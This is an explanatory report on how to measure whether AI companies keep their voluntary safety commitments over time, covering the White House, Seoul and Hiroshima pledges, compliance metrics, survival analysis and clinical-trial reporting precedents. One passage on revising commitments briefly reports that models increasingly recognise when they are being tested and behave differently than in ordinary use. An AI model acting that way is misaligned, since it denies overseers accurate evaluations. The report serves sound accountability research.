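# Measuring whether AI companies keep their voluntary safety commitments over time

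## What AI companies promised and how a promise can lapse

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company that no law required and that no regulator can enforce as such. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made several such promises to governments. They said they would test new models for severe risks (such as help with making biological weapons), publish the policies that govern the tests, and report the results. The oldest promises are now more than three years old. Checking whether the companies still keep them requires looking up what they have published and working out what they promised, which is less clear than it sounded in the announcements.

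The promises concern "frontier" AI. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which companies signed at the summit, defines this as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (quoted from the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). The threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, so a model that counted in 2024 would not count today, and a company whose models fall behind can arguably drop out of coverage without breaking any commitment.

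One of the two kinds of document that matter most is the safety framework, a company's standing policy on how it tests models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, dates the idea to 2023 and the first framework to September of that year. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The core of a framework is usually an if-then rule. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it can meaningfully help a novice, someone with only basic technical training, create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases the model.

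A system card is a company's report on one model, covering what it can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes publishing pre-release test results in a "model card" or "system card" as common practice. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), model cards go back to a 2018 proposal for documenting a single trained model, and Meta later argued for system cards on the ground that risk depends on the whole product around the model. Companies now use both names for much the same thing. A company sets out in its framework what it intends to do with any model, and readers can learn from the card whether it did so with a particular one.

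### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024.

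The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covers:

- red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails
- sharing information about risks with other companies and governments
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- bounties or prizes for outsiders who find flaws
- ways to mark AI-generated audio and images
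- public reports on what models can and cannot do
- research on societal risks
- using AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) points out that public reporting is the only one of the eight commitments in which companies promise to publish evidence. For every significant new public release within scope, a company must publish a report covering its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, the model's effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The report has to include results on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The commitment sets no deadline, so a report published a month after the model would arguably still satisfy the wording.

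The scope of the commitments also changed, which affects how many reports companies are expected to publish. In July the model-specific duties applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. Wang and colleagues note that when eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment. Read strictly, the July wording doesn't cover the world's second-best model, while the September wording requires a report whenever a company releases a model that beats its own previous best. Neither version covers small, cheap models.

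The other commitments are even vaguer. Companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", but it is unclear what would count as failing to do so. The text had no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators of their own to score the signatories. No one set up a mechanism to monitor the companies, either. More basically, Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could find something alarming, report it and release the model anyway without breaking its commitment.

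### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, filled part of that gap. Sixteen companies signed, nine of them American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Inflection AI and IBM. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in France on 10 February 2025.

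Three days before the Paris summit opened, MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI had joined the commitments. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the added names as the only change that day. The four companies therefore apparently took on the same deadline as the earlier signatories, with only a weekend to meet it. Anyone who counts missed deadlines has to decide whether it is fair to hold these four to that date.

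The signatories agreed that a framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company will keep risks below them, and lay out what happens if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring the risk down. They also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which limits how vague a threshold can be.

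Other parts of the commitments are less strict. The companies promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company judges that for itself. They also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so.

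### The Hiroshima questionnaire of February 2025

Japan started what became the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* when it chaired the group of rich democracies in 2023. The code lists eleven actions, including publishing transparency reports for all new significant releases and keeping them up to date. Much of the code includes the qualifier "as appropriate".

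The code became easier to check on 7 February 2025, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, opened a public questionnaire about it. At the launch, the OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had pledged to fill it in: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. It invited first reports by 15 April 2025. The questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections of mostly open questions. Some are directly relevant to whether companies keep their promises over time, such as how often a company updates its reports on its models and when it revises its risk policies.

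The OECD has been inconsistent about whether companies must report every year. Its launch announcement described them as "welcome" to update annually. *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (OECD, 2025) refers to "annual reporting expectations". Under the rules for a revised version, set out in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, companies must complete the form at least every twelve months and may lose their public listing if they don't. But when the OECD (2026) announced version 2.0 in May 2026, it again only invited companies to update annually. It is therefore unclear whether a company that filed in April 2025 and never again has broken a rule.

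OECD staff check that a company has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true. The company must attest that they are, and it can be delisted if its conduct does not match its submission.

### Which duties an outsider can check

| Promise | Duty | Date or trigger | What an outsider can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Report on a significant new model | Each release within scope; no number of days | A system card |
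| White House | Bounties or prizes for finding flaws | None | A public programme |
| White House | Protect unreleased weights from theft | None | Very little |
| Seoul | Publish a safety framework | French summit, 10 February 2025 | The framework |
| Seoul | Explain changes of approach | Each change | A public update with reasons |
| Seoul | Hold back a model that is too dangerous | The company's own finding that it cannot reduce the risk | Usually nothing |
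| Hiroshima | First completed questionnaire | 15 April 2025 | Answers on the OECD site |
| Hiroshima | Repeat questionnaire | Yearly, as a rule or an invitation | A newer set of answers |

Only the promised documents have calendar dates. The commitments that bear most directly on safety, withholding a dangerous model and protecting its weights from theft, leave the least public evidence. If a company quietly shelves a model because of a safety threshold, outsiders can't distinguish it from a model that never worked. Wang and colleagues note that a company may well keep a promise without publishing evidence of it. A missing document is a breach only if the company promised to provide it.

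### Six ways a promise can fail

- The document never appears. Mistral AI signed at Seoul in May 2024. In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, still had it among the signatories with no safety framework.
- It appears late. xAI had only a draft framework when the French summit opened. In March 2025 METR was still listing it as a draft, and the next version in the collection that Zhu (2026) assembled for *Silent Revision*, a study of how these policies change, dates from August. Whether xAI was six months late or on time depends on whether a draft counts.
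- It goes stale. Of the twelve developers in Zhu's collection, seven had put out a second labelled version of their framework by September 2026. The other five were still on their first.
- It leaves out what matters. In a survey of 100 model cards for *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), technical categories of information turned up more than 90% of the time, while safety-critical ones often turned up in fewer than half.
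- The company rewrites it to demand less. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu found that the revised text refers only to "historical rates", with no figure.
- Conduct contradicts it. Four major developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that three had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

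Only some of these cases are decay, meaning a fall over time in how fully a company keeps a promise. Mistral AI's missing framework is not decay, because the company never kept that promise more fully. One late document is not decay either, but a run of system cards with growing delays would be. A thin system card counts as decay only if the same company's earlier cards were fuller, and a single survey of 100 cards isn't enough to establish that. In the Bletchley case, Politico reported that three companies had not begun to keep their promise. It would be decay if they had given access for a year and then stopped.

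A safety framework can go stale without any change to its text, because the models it covers change. A framework from early 2025 is based on what its authors thought models could do then. As models become more capable, it may cover less and less of the danger, even if the company does nothing. It is hard to tell from the date alone how much less it covers, and some old frameworks may still be adequate.

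A promise can also expire. The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulation covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Disclosure rules are now in effect in California and the European Union, so a signatory could argue that parts of the commitments have expired.

### When a changed policy reflects learning

Rewriting is the hardest failure to classify because the company changes the promise itself. A company that now does less has fallen short of the old text but may fully comply with the new one. Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline.

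But a policy that demands less on paper isn't necessarily worse. The Seoul signatories agreed that their approaches might evolve given "the evolving state of the science", and that they would publish the reasons for any changes. In the UK government's press release for the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI's Anna Makanju praised the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 have provisions for updating.

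There are good reasons to revise safety commitments. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use. They also report that so many models score near the top of some benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish between them. A company that promised in 2023 to run a particular test might do better by 2026 to replace it with another, but the change would look like a broken promise in a crude comparison of the texts. Revisions can also add duties. In 2025, several developers added new sections on manipulation and misaligned models to their frameworks.

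For example, DeepMind replaced a threshold of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace of research ("2x") with one of substantial acceleration over an unspecified past. The change is defensible because a doubling may be a poor proxy for danger, and DeepMind's announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". But readers could at least have argued about whether AI had doubled the pace of research, and it is hard to see how anyone outside the company could establish that the new threshold had been met. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul condition that it should be possible to assess a breach.

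If a company has not published a list of its changes, outsiders mostly cannot tell whether a change is an adaptation or a weakening. Zhu draws this point from an earlier assessment of the frameworks. Outsiders can at least check whether the company announced the change and gave its reasons, as the Seoul signatories promised to do.

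## How to measure compliance over time

A claim such as "half of the companies still keep their promise" depends on what the analyst counts, which documents they consider due, when they start counting toward each deadline, and whether they judge a company by its first promise or its current policy. Two careful analysts can therefore get quite different percentages from the same documents. There is no agreed method for AI companies yet. According to Bengio and colleagues, outside assessments of whether developers follow their safety frameworks have so far been limited, partly because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists.

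### Companies, models or single commitments

The simplest unit for measuring compliance is the company. This works for a promise that a company keeps once, such as publishing a safety framework by a certain date, but it is too coarse for a duty that recurs with every release. For example, if a company publishes system cards for four of its five models, neither "compliant" nor "non-compliant" describes it accurately.

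Counting models solves that problem, but the companies with the most releases then dominate the result. Suppose one company releases twelve models and documents them all, while four others release two models each and document none. Then 60% of models have a system card, but only 20% of companies have kept the promise. Both figures are correct, and an analyst who publishes only one should explain why.

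The most detailed way to measure compliance is to score each commitment separately. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, which required 480 yes-or-no judgements. Two of them made each judgement independently and agreed on 363, or 76%. They attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

A compliance rate can also depend on how finely an analyst divides a text into commitments. Splitting one commitment into three triples its weight. This affects Zhu's silent revision rate, the share of material changes to a safety framework that the company does not identify in its own account of the revision. Companies often describe their changes by broad class, so dividing the commitments further raises the rate even though the companies have hidden nothing more. Zhu therefore recalculated the rate for whole sections of the documents. Analysts could run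 the same check on other compliance rates.

### What is due, and when the clock starts

The denominator of any compliance rate is the number of items due. For the White House reports, that number depends on which of the two scope wordings an analyst applies. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model as of 31 December 2024 instead of counting every model. This made the companies easier to compare, but the researchers acknowledge that other models may also have been in scope.

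It is also unclear which date to count from when judging whether a model report is on time, since a company may announce a model, open it to a few customers and only later offer it to everyone. The White House text sets no deadline, so an analyst has to choose one. It would be reasonable to show results for several deadlines, such as the day of release, 30 days later and 90 days later.

Companies also join at different times. When Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, the first seven White House signatories had had 17 months to act and Apple five. To compare companies fairly, a researcher would assess each one the same number of months after it signed.

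### The original promise or the latest one

Suppose a company promises to test its models every three months, later changes this to every six months, and then tests twice a year. It has done half the testing it originally promised and all the testing it promises now. The original wording is the better standard for judging whether the company did what it won credit for promising, while the latest wording is better for checking whether staff follow the current rules.

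An analyst can calculate both. The difference between them is how much of the company's compliance comes from rewriting the promise, though the rewrite may have been sensible.

Scoring companies only against the latest wording of their commitments would hide any weakening. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) assessed twelve developers against 65 criteria and found that some appeared to have weakened their commitments over time without explanation. But scoring against the original wording requires a saved copy, and Zhu could not retrieve three versions known to exist.

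### Filing rate, on-time rate and staleness

Once an analyst has made these choices, the basic measures are simple:

- Filing rate = documents published ÷ documents due
- On-time rate = documents published by their deadline ÷ documents due
- Staleness = time since the last update ÷ promised interval between updates

The on-time rate for a past deadline never changes, but the filing rate can keep rising as late documents arrive. Comparing filing rates from different years can therefore make compliance seem to decline when it hasn't. Clinical trials, many of which are supposed to report their results publicly, show how large this effect can be. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials and found results in some form for 58% within two years of completion and 81% within five. Comparing five-year-old trials with two-year-old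 ones could show a drop of 23 percentage points even if researchers' habits had not changed. Comparing both groups at the same age, for example one year after each deadline, avoids this problem.

A staleness above 1 means that an update is overdue. For example, if the Hiroshima questionnaire requires yearly updates, a company that answered it on 15 April 2025 and never again would have a staleness of about 1.6 in early December 2026. If yearly updates are only invited, staleness can't be calculated because there is no promised interval to divide by. An analyst can instead count the models the company has released since its last update. For a safety framework, that count is probably more informative than the number of months.

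### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, ten companies sign a promise to publish a report every year. Eight of them publish one in year one, seven in year two, five in year three and four in year four. Two more companies sign in year three and publish reports in years three and four.

| Year | Original signatories that filed | Newcomers that filed | Total reports | Filing rate, all signatories | Filing rate, original ten |
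|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | – | 8 | 8/10 = 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 7 | – | 7 | 7/10 = 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7/12 = 58% | 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6/12 = 50% | 40% |

The filing rate among the original ten companies has halved, but the total number of reports has fallen only slightly (8, 7, 7, 6) because newcomers have filed too. Tracking a fixed panel, meaning the same set of companies from one date to the next, keeps newcomers' reports from masking the drop.

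New signatories can also lower the average score even if no company's compliance gets worse. In Wang and colleagues' scores, the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, and Apple, which signed later, scored 13%. The average is therefore 69% for the first seven, 56% for the first fifteen and 53% for all sixteen. All these scores describe the same date, so the averages differ only because they include different companies. If the three averages had been published in successive years, compliance would have appeared to decline.

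A fixed panel gets less representative as the industry changes. A panel chosen in 2023 could omit a company that builds one of the most capable models of 2026. The best approach is to publish the panel's compliance rate next to the rate for all companies.

### How long companies keep complying

The filing rate of the original ten still mixes companies that stopped filing with two that did not file even in year one. Only the companies that stopped show decay. To isolate them, an analyst can follow the eight companies that filed in year one. If no company resumes filing after it stops, and the other two never file, 4 of the 8 are still filing in year four, or 50%.

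This calculation goes wrong if a company's duty ends for some reason other than a breach. Suppose one of the two companies that stopped in year three had left the AI business before that year's report was due. It didn't break its promise, because it no longer owed a report, but nobody knows whether it would have gone on keeping it. Statisticians call such a case "censored". Medical researchers have the same problem. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains that cancer studies usually end before every patient has had the event of interest, such as a relapse, so the time to the event is unknown for some patients.

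The standard solution is the Kaplan-Meier estimate. At each deadline, the analyst takes the companies that have complied so far and still owe a report, and works out what share of them file. The estimate is the product of these shares:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

S(t) is the estimated share of companies still complying after deadline t. For each deadline, n is the number of companies that have complied so far and still owe a report, and d is the number of those that fail to file it. A plot of S(t) against time is a survival curve. For the eight companies, starting after their first report:

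- In year two, eight companies owe a report and one fails to file, which gives 7/8.
- Before the year-three deadline one company leaves the field. Six owe a report and one fails to file, which gives 5/6.
- In year four, five companies owe a report and one fails to file, which gives 4/5.

The estimate is 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5, or about 58%. If the departing company had broken its promise instead of leaving, the middle term would have been 5/7 and the estimate exactly 50%.

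The method assumes that companies that leave would have behaved like those that stay, which may well be false. A company about to quit the field may already be cutting safety staff. In the example, the result would be 50% if the departed company would have stopped filing anyway and 63% if it would have filed in both remaining years. With so few companies, this whole range is easy to show.

Survival curves can also include the newcomers, because time can be counted from each company's own first report. Both newcomers filed a second report, so nine of the ten companies that owed one filed it. The newcomers then drop out of the calculation, since their third reports are not yet due. The estimate becomes 9/10 × 5/6 × 4/5, or 60%.

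The analyst has to define failure before drawing the curve. If a report three weeks late counts as a failure, a company may "fail" in year two and then file on time for a decade. The basic curve can't show a company recovering, so it works best for lapses that are usually permanent. The yearly filing rate is a better measure for companies that miss one year and then resume filing.

### Promises that nothing has triggered

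Some commitments apply only under certain conditions, such as the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. If a company has never had such a model, its compliance rate for that promise is undefined because there are no cases to count. Recording the rate as 100% would give the company credit for a decision it has never had to make.

Counting companies to which a commitment doesn't apply can noticeably change the results. In Wang and colleagues' study, the commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, at 92%. But many companies met it "vacuously" because they make no audio or image models. Among the eight companies that do, the average was 84%, which was still higher than for any other commitment.

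It would be better to record a conditional promise as kept, broken or not triggered, and to calculate the compliance rate only from cases in which the condition arose. Outside observers, though, may record a promise as not triggered only because the company has not announced that the condition arose.

Analysts can learn more by checking whether a company did the testing that comes before a decision to hold a model back. If the company promised to test every covered model for a dangerous ability, it must do so whatever the tests find. A company that skipped the test can't know whether it should have held the model back.

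### When there are only ten companies

With ten signatories, each company is worth ten percentage points. Zhu attaches a Wilson interval to every rate, because this type of confidence interval works better than the usual one for small numbers. For a rate p among n cases, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For the original ten companies in the invented example, the interval for the filing rate runs from 49% to 94% in year one and from 17% to 69% in year four. The two intervals overlap even though the filing rate halved.

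But the ten companies are all the original signatories, not a sample of them, so the fall in filing from eight to four has no sampling uncertainty. An interval can only describe uncertainty about whether there is an underlying tendency to stop filing that would continue or appear in another group. Zhu, who tried to collect every public version of the frameworks, likewise interprets intervals as statements about "the process that generated the observed revisions".

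Comparing the two intervals also ignores that the same companies appear in both years. Four stopped filing and none started. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. This is weak evidence of a general tendency to stop.

Using a finer unit doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhu traced 710 commitments, but they came from only twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Changes within a pair are related, so treating them as independent would overstate the precision of the results. Zhu's main test of whether the form of a company's account matters therefore compares whole pairs. For the same reason, a hundred system cards from five companies are much weaker evidence about the industry than a hundred cards from a hundred companies. When the numbers are this small, a list of which companies filed and which did not is more useful than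 a percentage.

### How researchers track missing clinical trial results

Medical researchers have used many of these methods on thousands of reports. The US FDA Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires sponsors of certain trials to post their results on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. A rule that took effect in January 2017 clarified which trials the law covers and provided for fines of more than $10,000 a day. The methods carry over well to voluntary AI commitments, but the compliance figures do not predict how often companies will keep those commitments, because posting trial results is a legal duty.

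In February 2018, according to the Bennett Institute's *FDAAA TrialsTracker Milestones* (2018), researchers at the University of Oxford launched a website that automatically checks the registry, names overdue trials and ranks their sponsors. The Bennett Institute's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* explains how they decide what is overdue:

- The clock starts at the "primary completion date", the last patient visit for measuring the trial's main outcomes, even if other follow-up continues for years.
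- They wait 30 days after the deadline before calling a trial overdue, to allow for delays at the registry.
- If a sponsor has an official certificate of delay, they assume it lasts for the full two years allowed.
- A journal article does not count, because the law requires results in the registry's own format.
- If a sponsor submits results and then cancels the submission, the trial goes into a separate overdue category.

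AI companies' promises leave many similar questions open, such as whether a blog post with some test results counts as a system card. The answers can greatly change the measured compliance rate. For example, 69% of the Californian trials had results in a journal article, but only 46% had a summary in the registry.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, used this approach for the first full study of compliance with the 2017 rule. They began with all 316,342 trials on the registry in September 2019. They removed 294,817 that the rule did not cover, 16,650 that were not yet due and 666 with certificates of delay, which left 4,209. When missing data made it unclear whether a trial was due, they left it out to avoid wrongly accusing a sponsor.

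Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of the 4,209 trials (41%). They had reported another 964 late, which brought the total to 2,686 (64%), and had still not reported the other 1,523. With this many trials, the 95% confidence interval for the on-time rate is only about three percentage points wide.

DeVito and colleagues also drew Kaplan-Meier curves of the time from a trial's completion to the reporting of its results, treating trials that had not yet reported as censored. The median time was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows. Counting only the trials that had reported would have excluded the worst offenders and made the delay look shorter. The same method would work for the time between an AI model's release and the publication of its system card.

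Companies reported 50% of their trials on time, compared with 34% for other non-government sponsors and 31% for the US government, according to Medical Xpress' *Fewer than half of US clinical trials have complied with the law* (2020). But the curves also showed that once a trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported if its sponsor was a company, a pattern that the overall rates don't show.

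DeVito and colleagues repeated the count for each month from March 2018 to September 2019 to look for change over time. The share of trials reported on time had levelled off by July 2018. Each monthly figure covers all trials due up to that point, so a recent change in behaviour would show up only gradually. An analyst looking for a decline in AI reporting should also calculate a separate rate for each year's new deadlines.

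Comparisons between different studies are much less reliable. Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that sponsors had reported results within a year for only 13% of 13,327 trials. The difference between that 13% and the later 41% doesn't show how much reporting improved. DeVito and colleagues point out that the earlier researchers lacked some of the data needed to identify the trials covered by the law, and so included trials that were not required to report. Reporting probably did improve somewhat, since Tidmarsh, in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, cites a study he co-authored that found better reporting after the 2017 rule.

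The choice of standard can matter even more than the choice of data. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found 1,468 trials whose registry results were overdue in October 2020 under the World Health Organization's best practice. The tracker counted only four of them as breaches of American law. The true number was probably higher, because the tracker did not yet reflect a court ruling from that February that had extended the law to many older trials.

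The most recent official figure has the same problem. The FDA (2026), the American drug regulator, found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very probably required to report them. That is lower than the 36% still missing results in the 2019 data, but the FDA used its own method to decide which trials were due, so the difference may not be an improvement. In March 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

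## How many companies filed the safety documents they promised

The Seoul commitment is the easiest to count because each signatory promised one safety framework by the opening of the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. About half the companies met that deadline. The share had risen to 60% a week later and was still 60% in September 2026.

### The rush before the Paris summit

Zhu dated every published version of the frameworks, so readers can work out the count for any day. Three of the sixteen original signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) had detailed policies before they signed, as METR noted in August 2024, so publishing a framework required nothing new of them. Naver published its framework in June 2024. The next original signatory to publish was Meta, on 3 February 2025, a week before the deadline. G42 followed on 6 February, Microsoft on 8 February, Amazon on 9 February and xAI,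 with a draft, on the day of the deadline. Cohere published on 11 February, the day after the summit opened.

Of the four late signatories, Magic had already published a policy in July 2024, and Nvidia published one on 17 February, ten days after joining. MiniMax and 01.AI published nothing.

| Date | Original sixteen with a framework | All twenty with a framework |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 (signing) | 3 (19%) | – |
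| 31 January 2025 | 4 (25%) | – |
| 10 February 2025 (deadline) | 9 (56%) | 10 (50%) |
| 17 February 2025 | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |
| September 2026 | 10 (63%) | 12 (60%) |

The table counts xAI's draft. Without it, the on-time rate is 50% for the original sixteen companies and 45% for all twenty. The draft could reasonably be left out because xAI didn't treat it as finished. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported in May that the company had missed its own deadline for a final version, which appeared on 20 August.

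Seven of the twelve frameworks came out within fifteen days of each other. Some of these companies would probably have published eventually anyway, but the timing suggests that a fixed deadline tied to a summit made them publish sooner, though other companies still missed it.

### The count since then

METR (2025) counted twelve frameworks in March 2025, and its list still had the same twelve in December. Six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

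The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published something else. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. The filing rate depends on what an analyst does with them:

- If neither document counts, 12 of 20 companies have filed, or 60%.
- If the analyst sets both companies aside as unclear, the rate is 12 of 18, or 67%.
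- If both documents count, it is 14 of 20, or 70%.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses a strict count and reports that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese ones. This count fits the commitment's wording better, because the Seoul text asks for a framework "focused on severe risks" and METR describes IBM's document as lacking that focus. Samsung's document is harder to dismiss by its title alone, but it is a phone maker's policy for small models on its own devices, which is quite different from what the signatories described.

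There is little sign of new filings in 2026. Zhu still found only twelve developers with a framework in September. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, assessed nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. It found no published framework from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and advised Mistral to publish one. It gave the same advice to Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, but neither had signed at Seoul, so their missing frameworks don't affect the filing rate. Those missing frameworks may matter just as much to a reader worried about the models themselves.

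Mistral's Seoul framework was 21 months overdue in November 2026, when the company made another safety pledge. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety, which includes shutdown mechanisms.

The steady 60% rate is poor evidence that companies are keeping their promises over time. A signatory that has published its first framework stays in the count unless it takes the document down, so the rate could hardly have fallen even if every company had stopped following its framework.

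### A stricter test of the same promise

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published a much harsher assessment of the original sixteen signatories. It found that six of them (38%) had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment, although ten had published a framework or a draft by then. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

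The two figures differ because The Midas Project assessed what was in the documents. The ten companies that failed included xAI and Meta, even though Meta had published a week early. The six companies with no framework presumably all failed, which would mean the other four had published something that didn't satisfy the whole promise.

The Seoul commitments have eight numbered paragraphs, some with several parts. For instance, a framework must explain how the company chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. To pass, a company must satisfy every paragraph in full. If it had a 90% chance of satisfying each one, independently of the others, it would pass only 43% of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). A company that misses one part gets the same failing result as a company that publishes nothing, so the letter grades are a useful addition.

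The grades also require more judgement than a count. The Midas Project found risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Another reader could reasonably grade those thresholds more leniently, but it takes little judgement to see that Mistral had no framework.

### How old the frameworks are

A company that published its framework on time in February 2025 may not have revised it since. The table uses Zhu's dates to show the number of full months between each company's latest labelled version and 1 September 2026.

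| Company | First published | Latest version | Age in full months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | July 2026 | 1 |
| Naver | June 2024 | July 2026 | 1 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | June 2026 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April 2026 | 4 |
| Meta | February 2025 | April 2026 | 4 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | February 2026 | 6 or 7 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 |
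| Nvidia | February 2025 | never revised | 18 |
| Cohere | February 2025 | never revised | 18 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | never revised | 18 |
| G42 | February 2025 | never revised | 18 |
| Magic | July 2024 | never revised | 25 |

Six of the twelve companies published a new version of their safety document in 2026, and the other six have texts at least 16 months old. Anthropic has revised most often, with nine labelled versions. Its policy was still at version 3.4, from July, when METR listed it in November 2026.

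These figures show how old each document is, but not whether it is overdue for an update, because the Seoul text sets no interval for updates. A company's own promises don't always set one either. Microsoft's first framework promised "an explicit discussion" every six months about how to improve it. The next version came a year later, but Microsoft could have held both discussions and decided to change nothing.

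The age of OpenAI's policy depends on which documents count. Its Preparedness Framework was more than a year old when the US government restricted the release of its Sol model in mid-2026, which the Future of Life Institute mentions in its index. OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, but Zhu treats it as a companion to the main framework, not a new version. Counting it would cut the policy's age from 16 months to three.

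Age matters most when a framework depends on a particular measurement. Magic's policy includes a trigger at a 50% score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The company chose that figure in light of the scores of models available in mid-2024. Within three weeks it had replaced those comparison scores with newer ones, and it has published no revision since. A general promise to test for help with biological weapons goes out of date more slowly than the tests used to carry it out.

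A recent date on a safety document is not necessarily a good sign, since the new version may promise less than the old one or exist mainly to satisfy a new disclosure law.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The Hiroshima questionnaire is better suited to measuring decay, because the OECD invites companies to fill it in every year. Of the thirteen companies that pledged at the launch, seven have a publication date on the OECD's list of reports that is on or before the target of 15 April 2025. Five more (SoftBank, Google, KDDI, Fujitsu and Rakuten) followed within eight days, and Amazon's report appeared on 31 October. The on-time rate is 54%, rising to 92% with an eight-day grace period and 100% by the end of October. The 54% figure may be too low, because the list shows when the OECD published the reports, and companies may have submitted them earlier.

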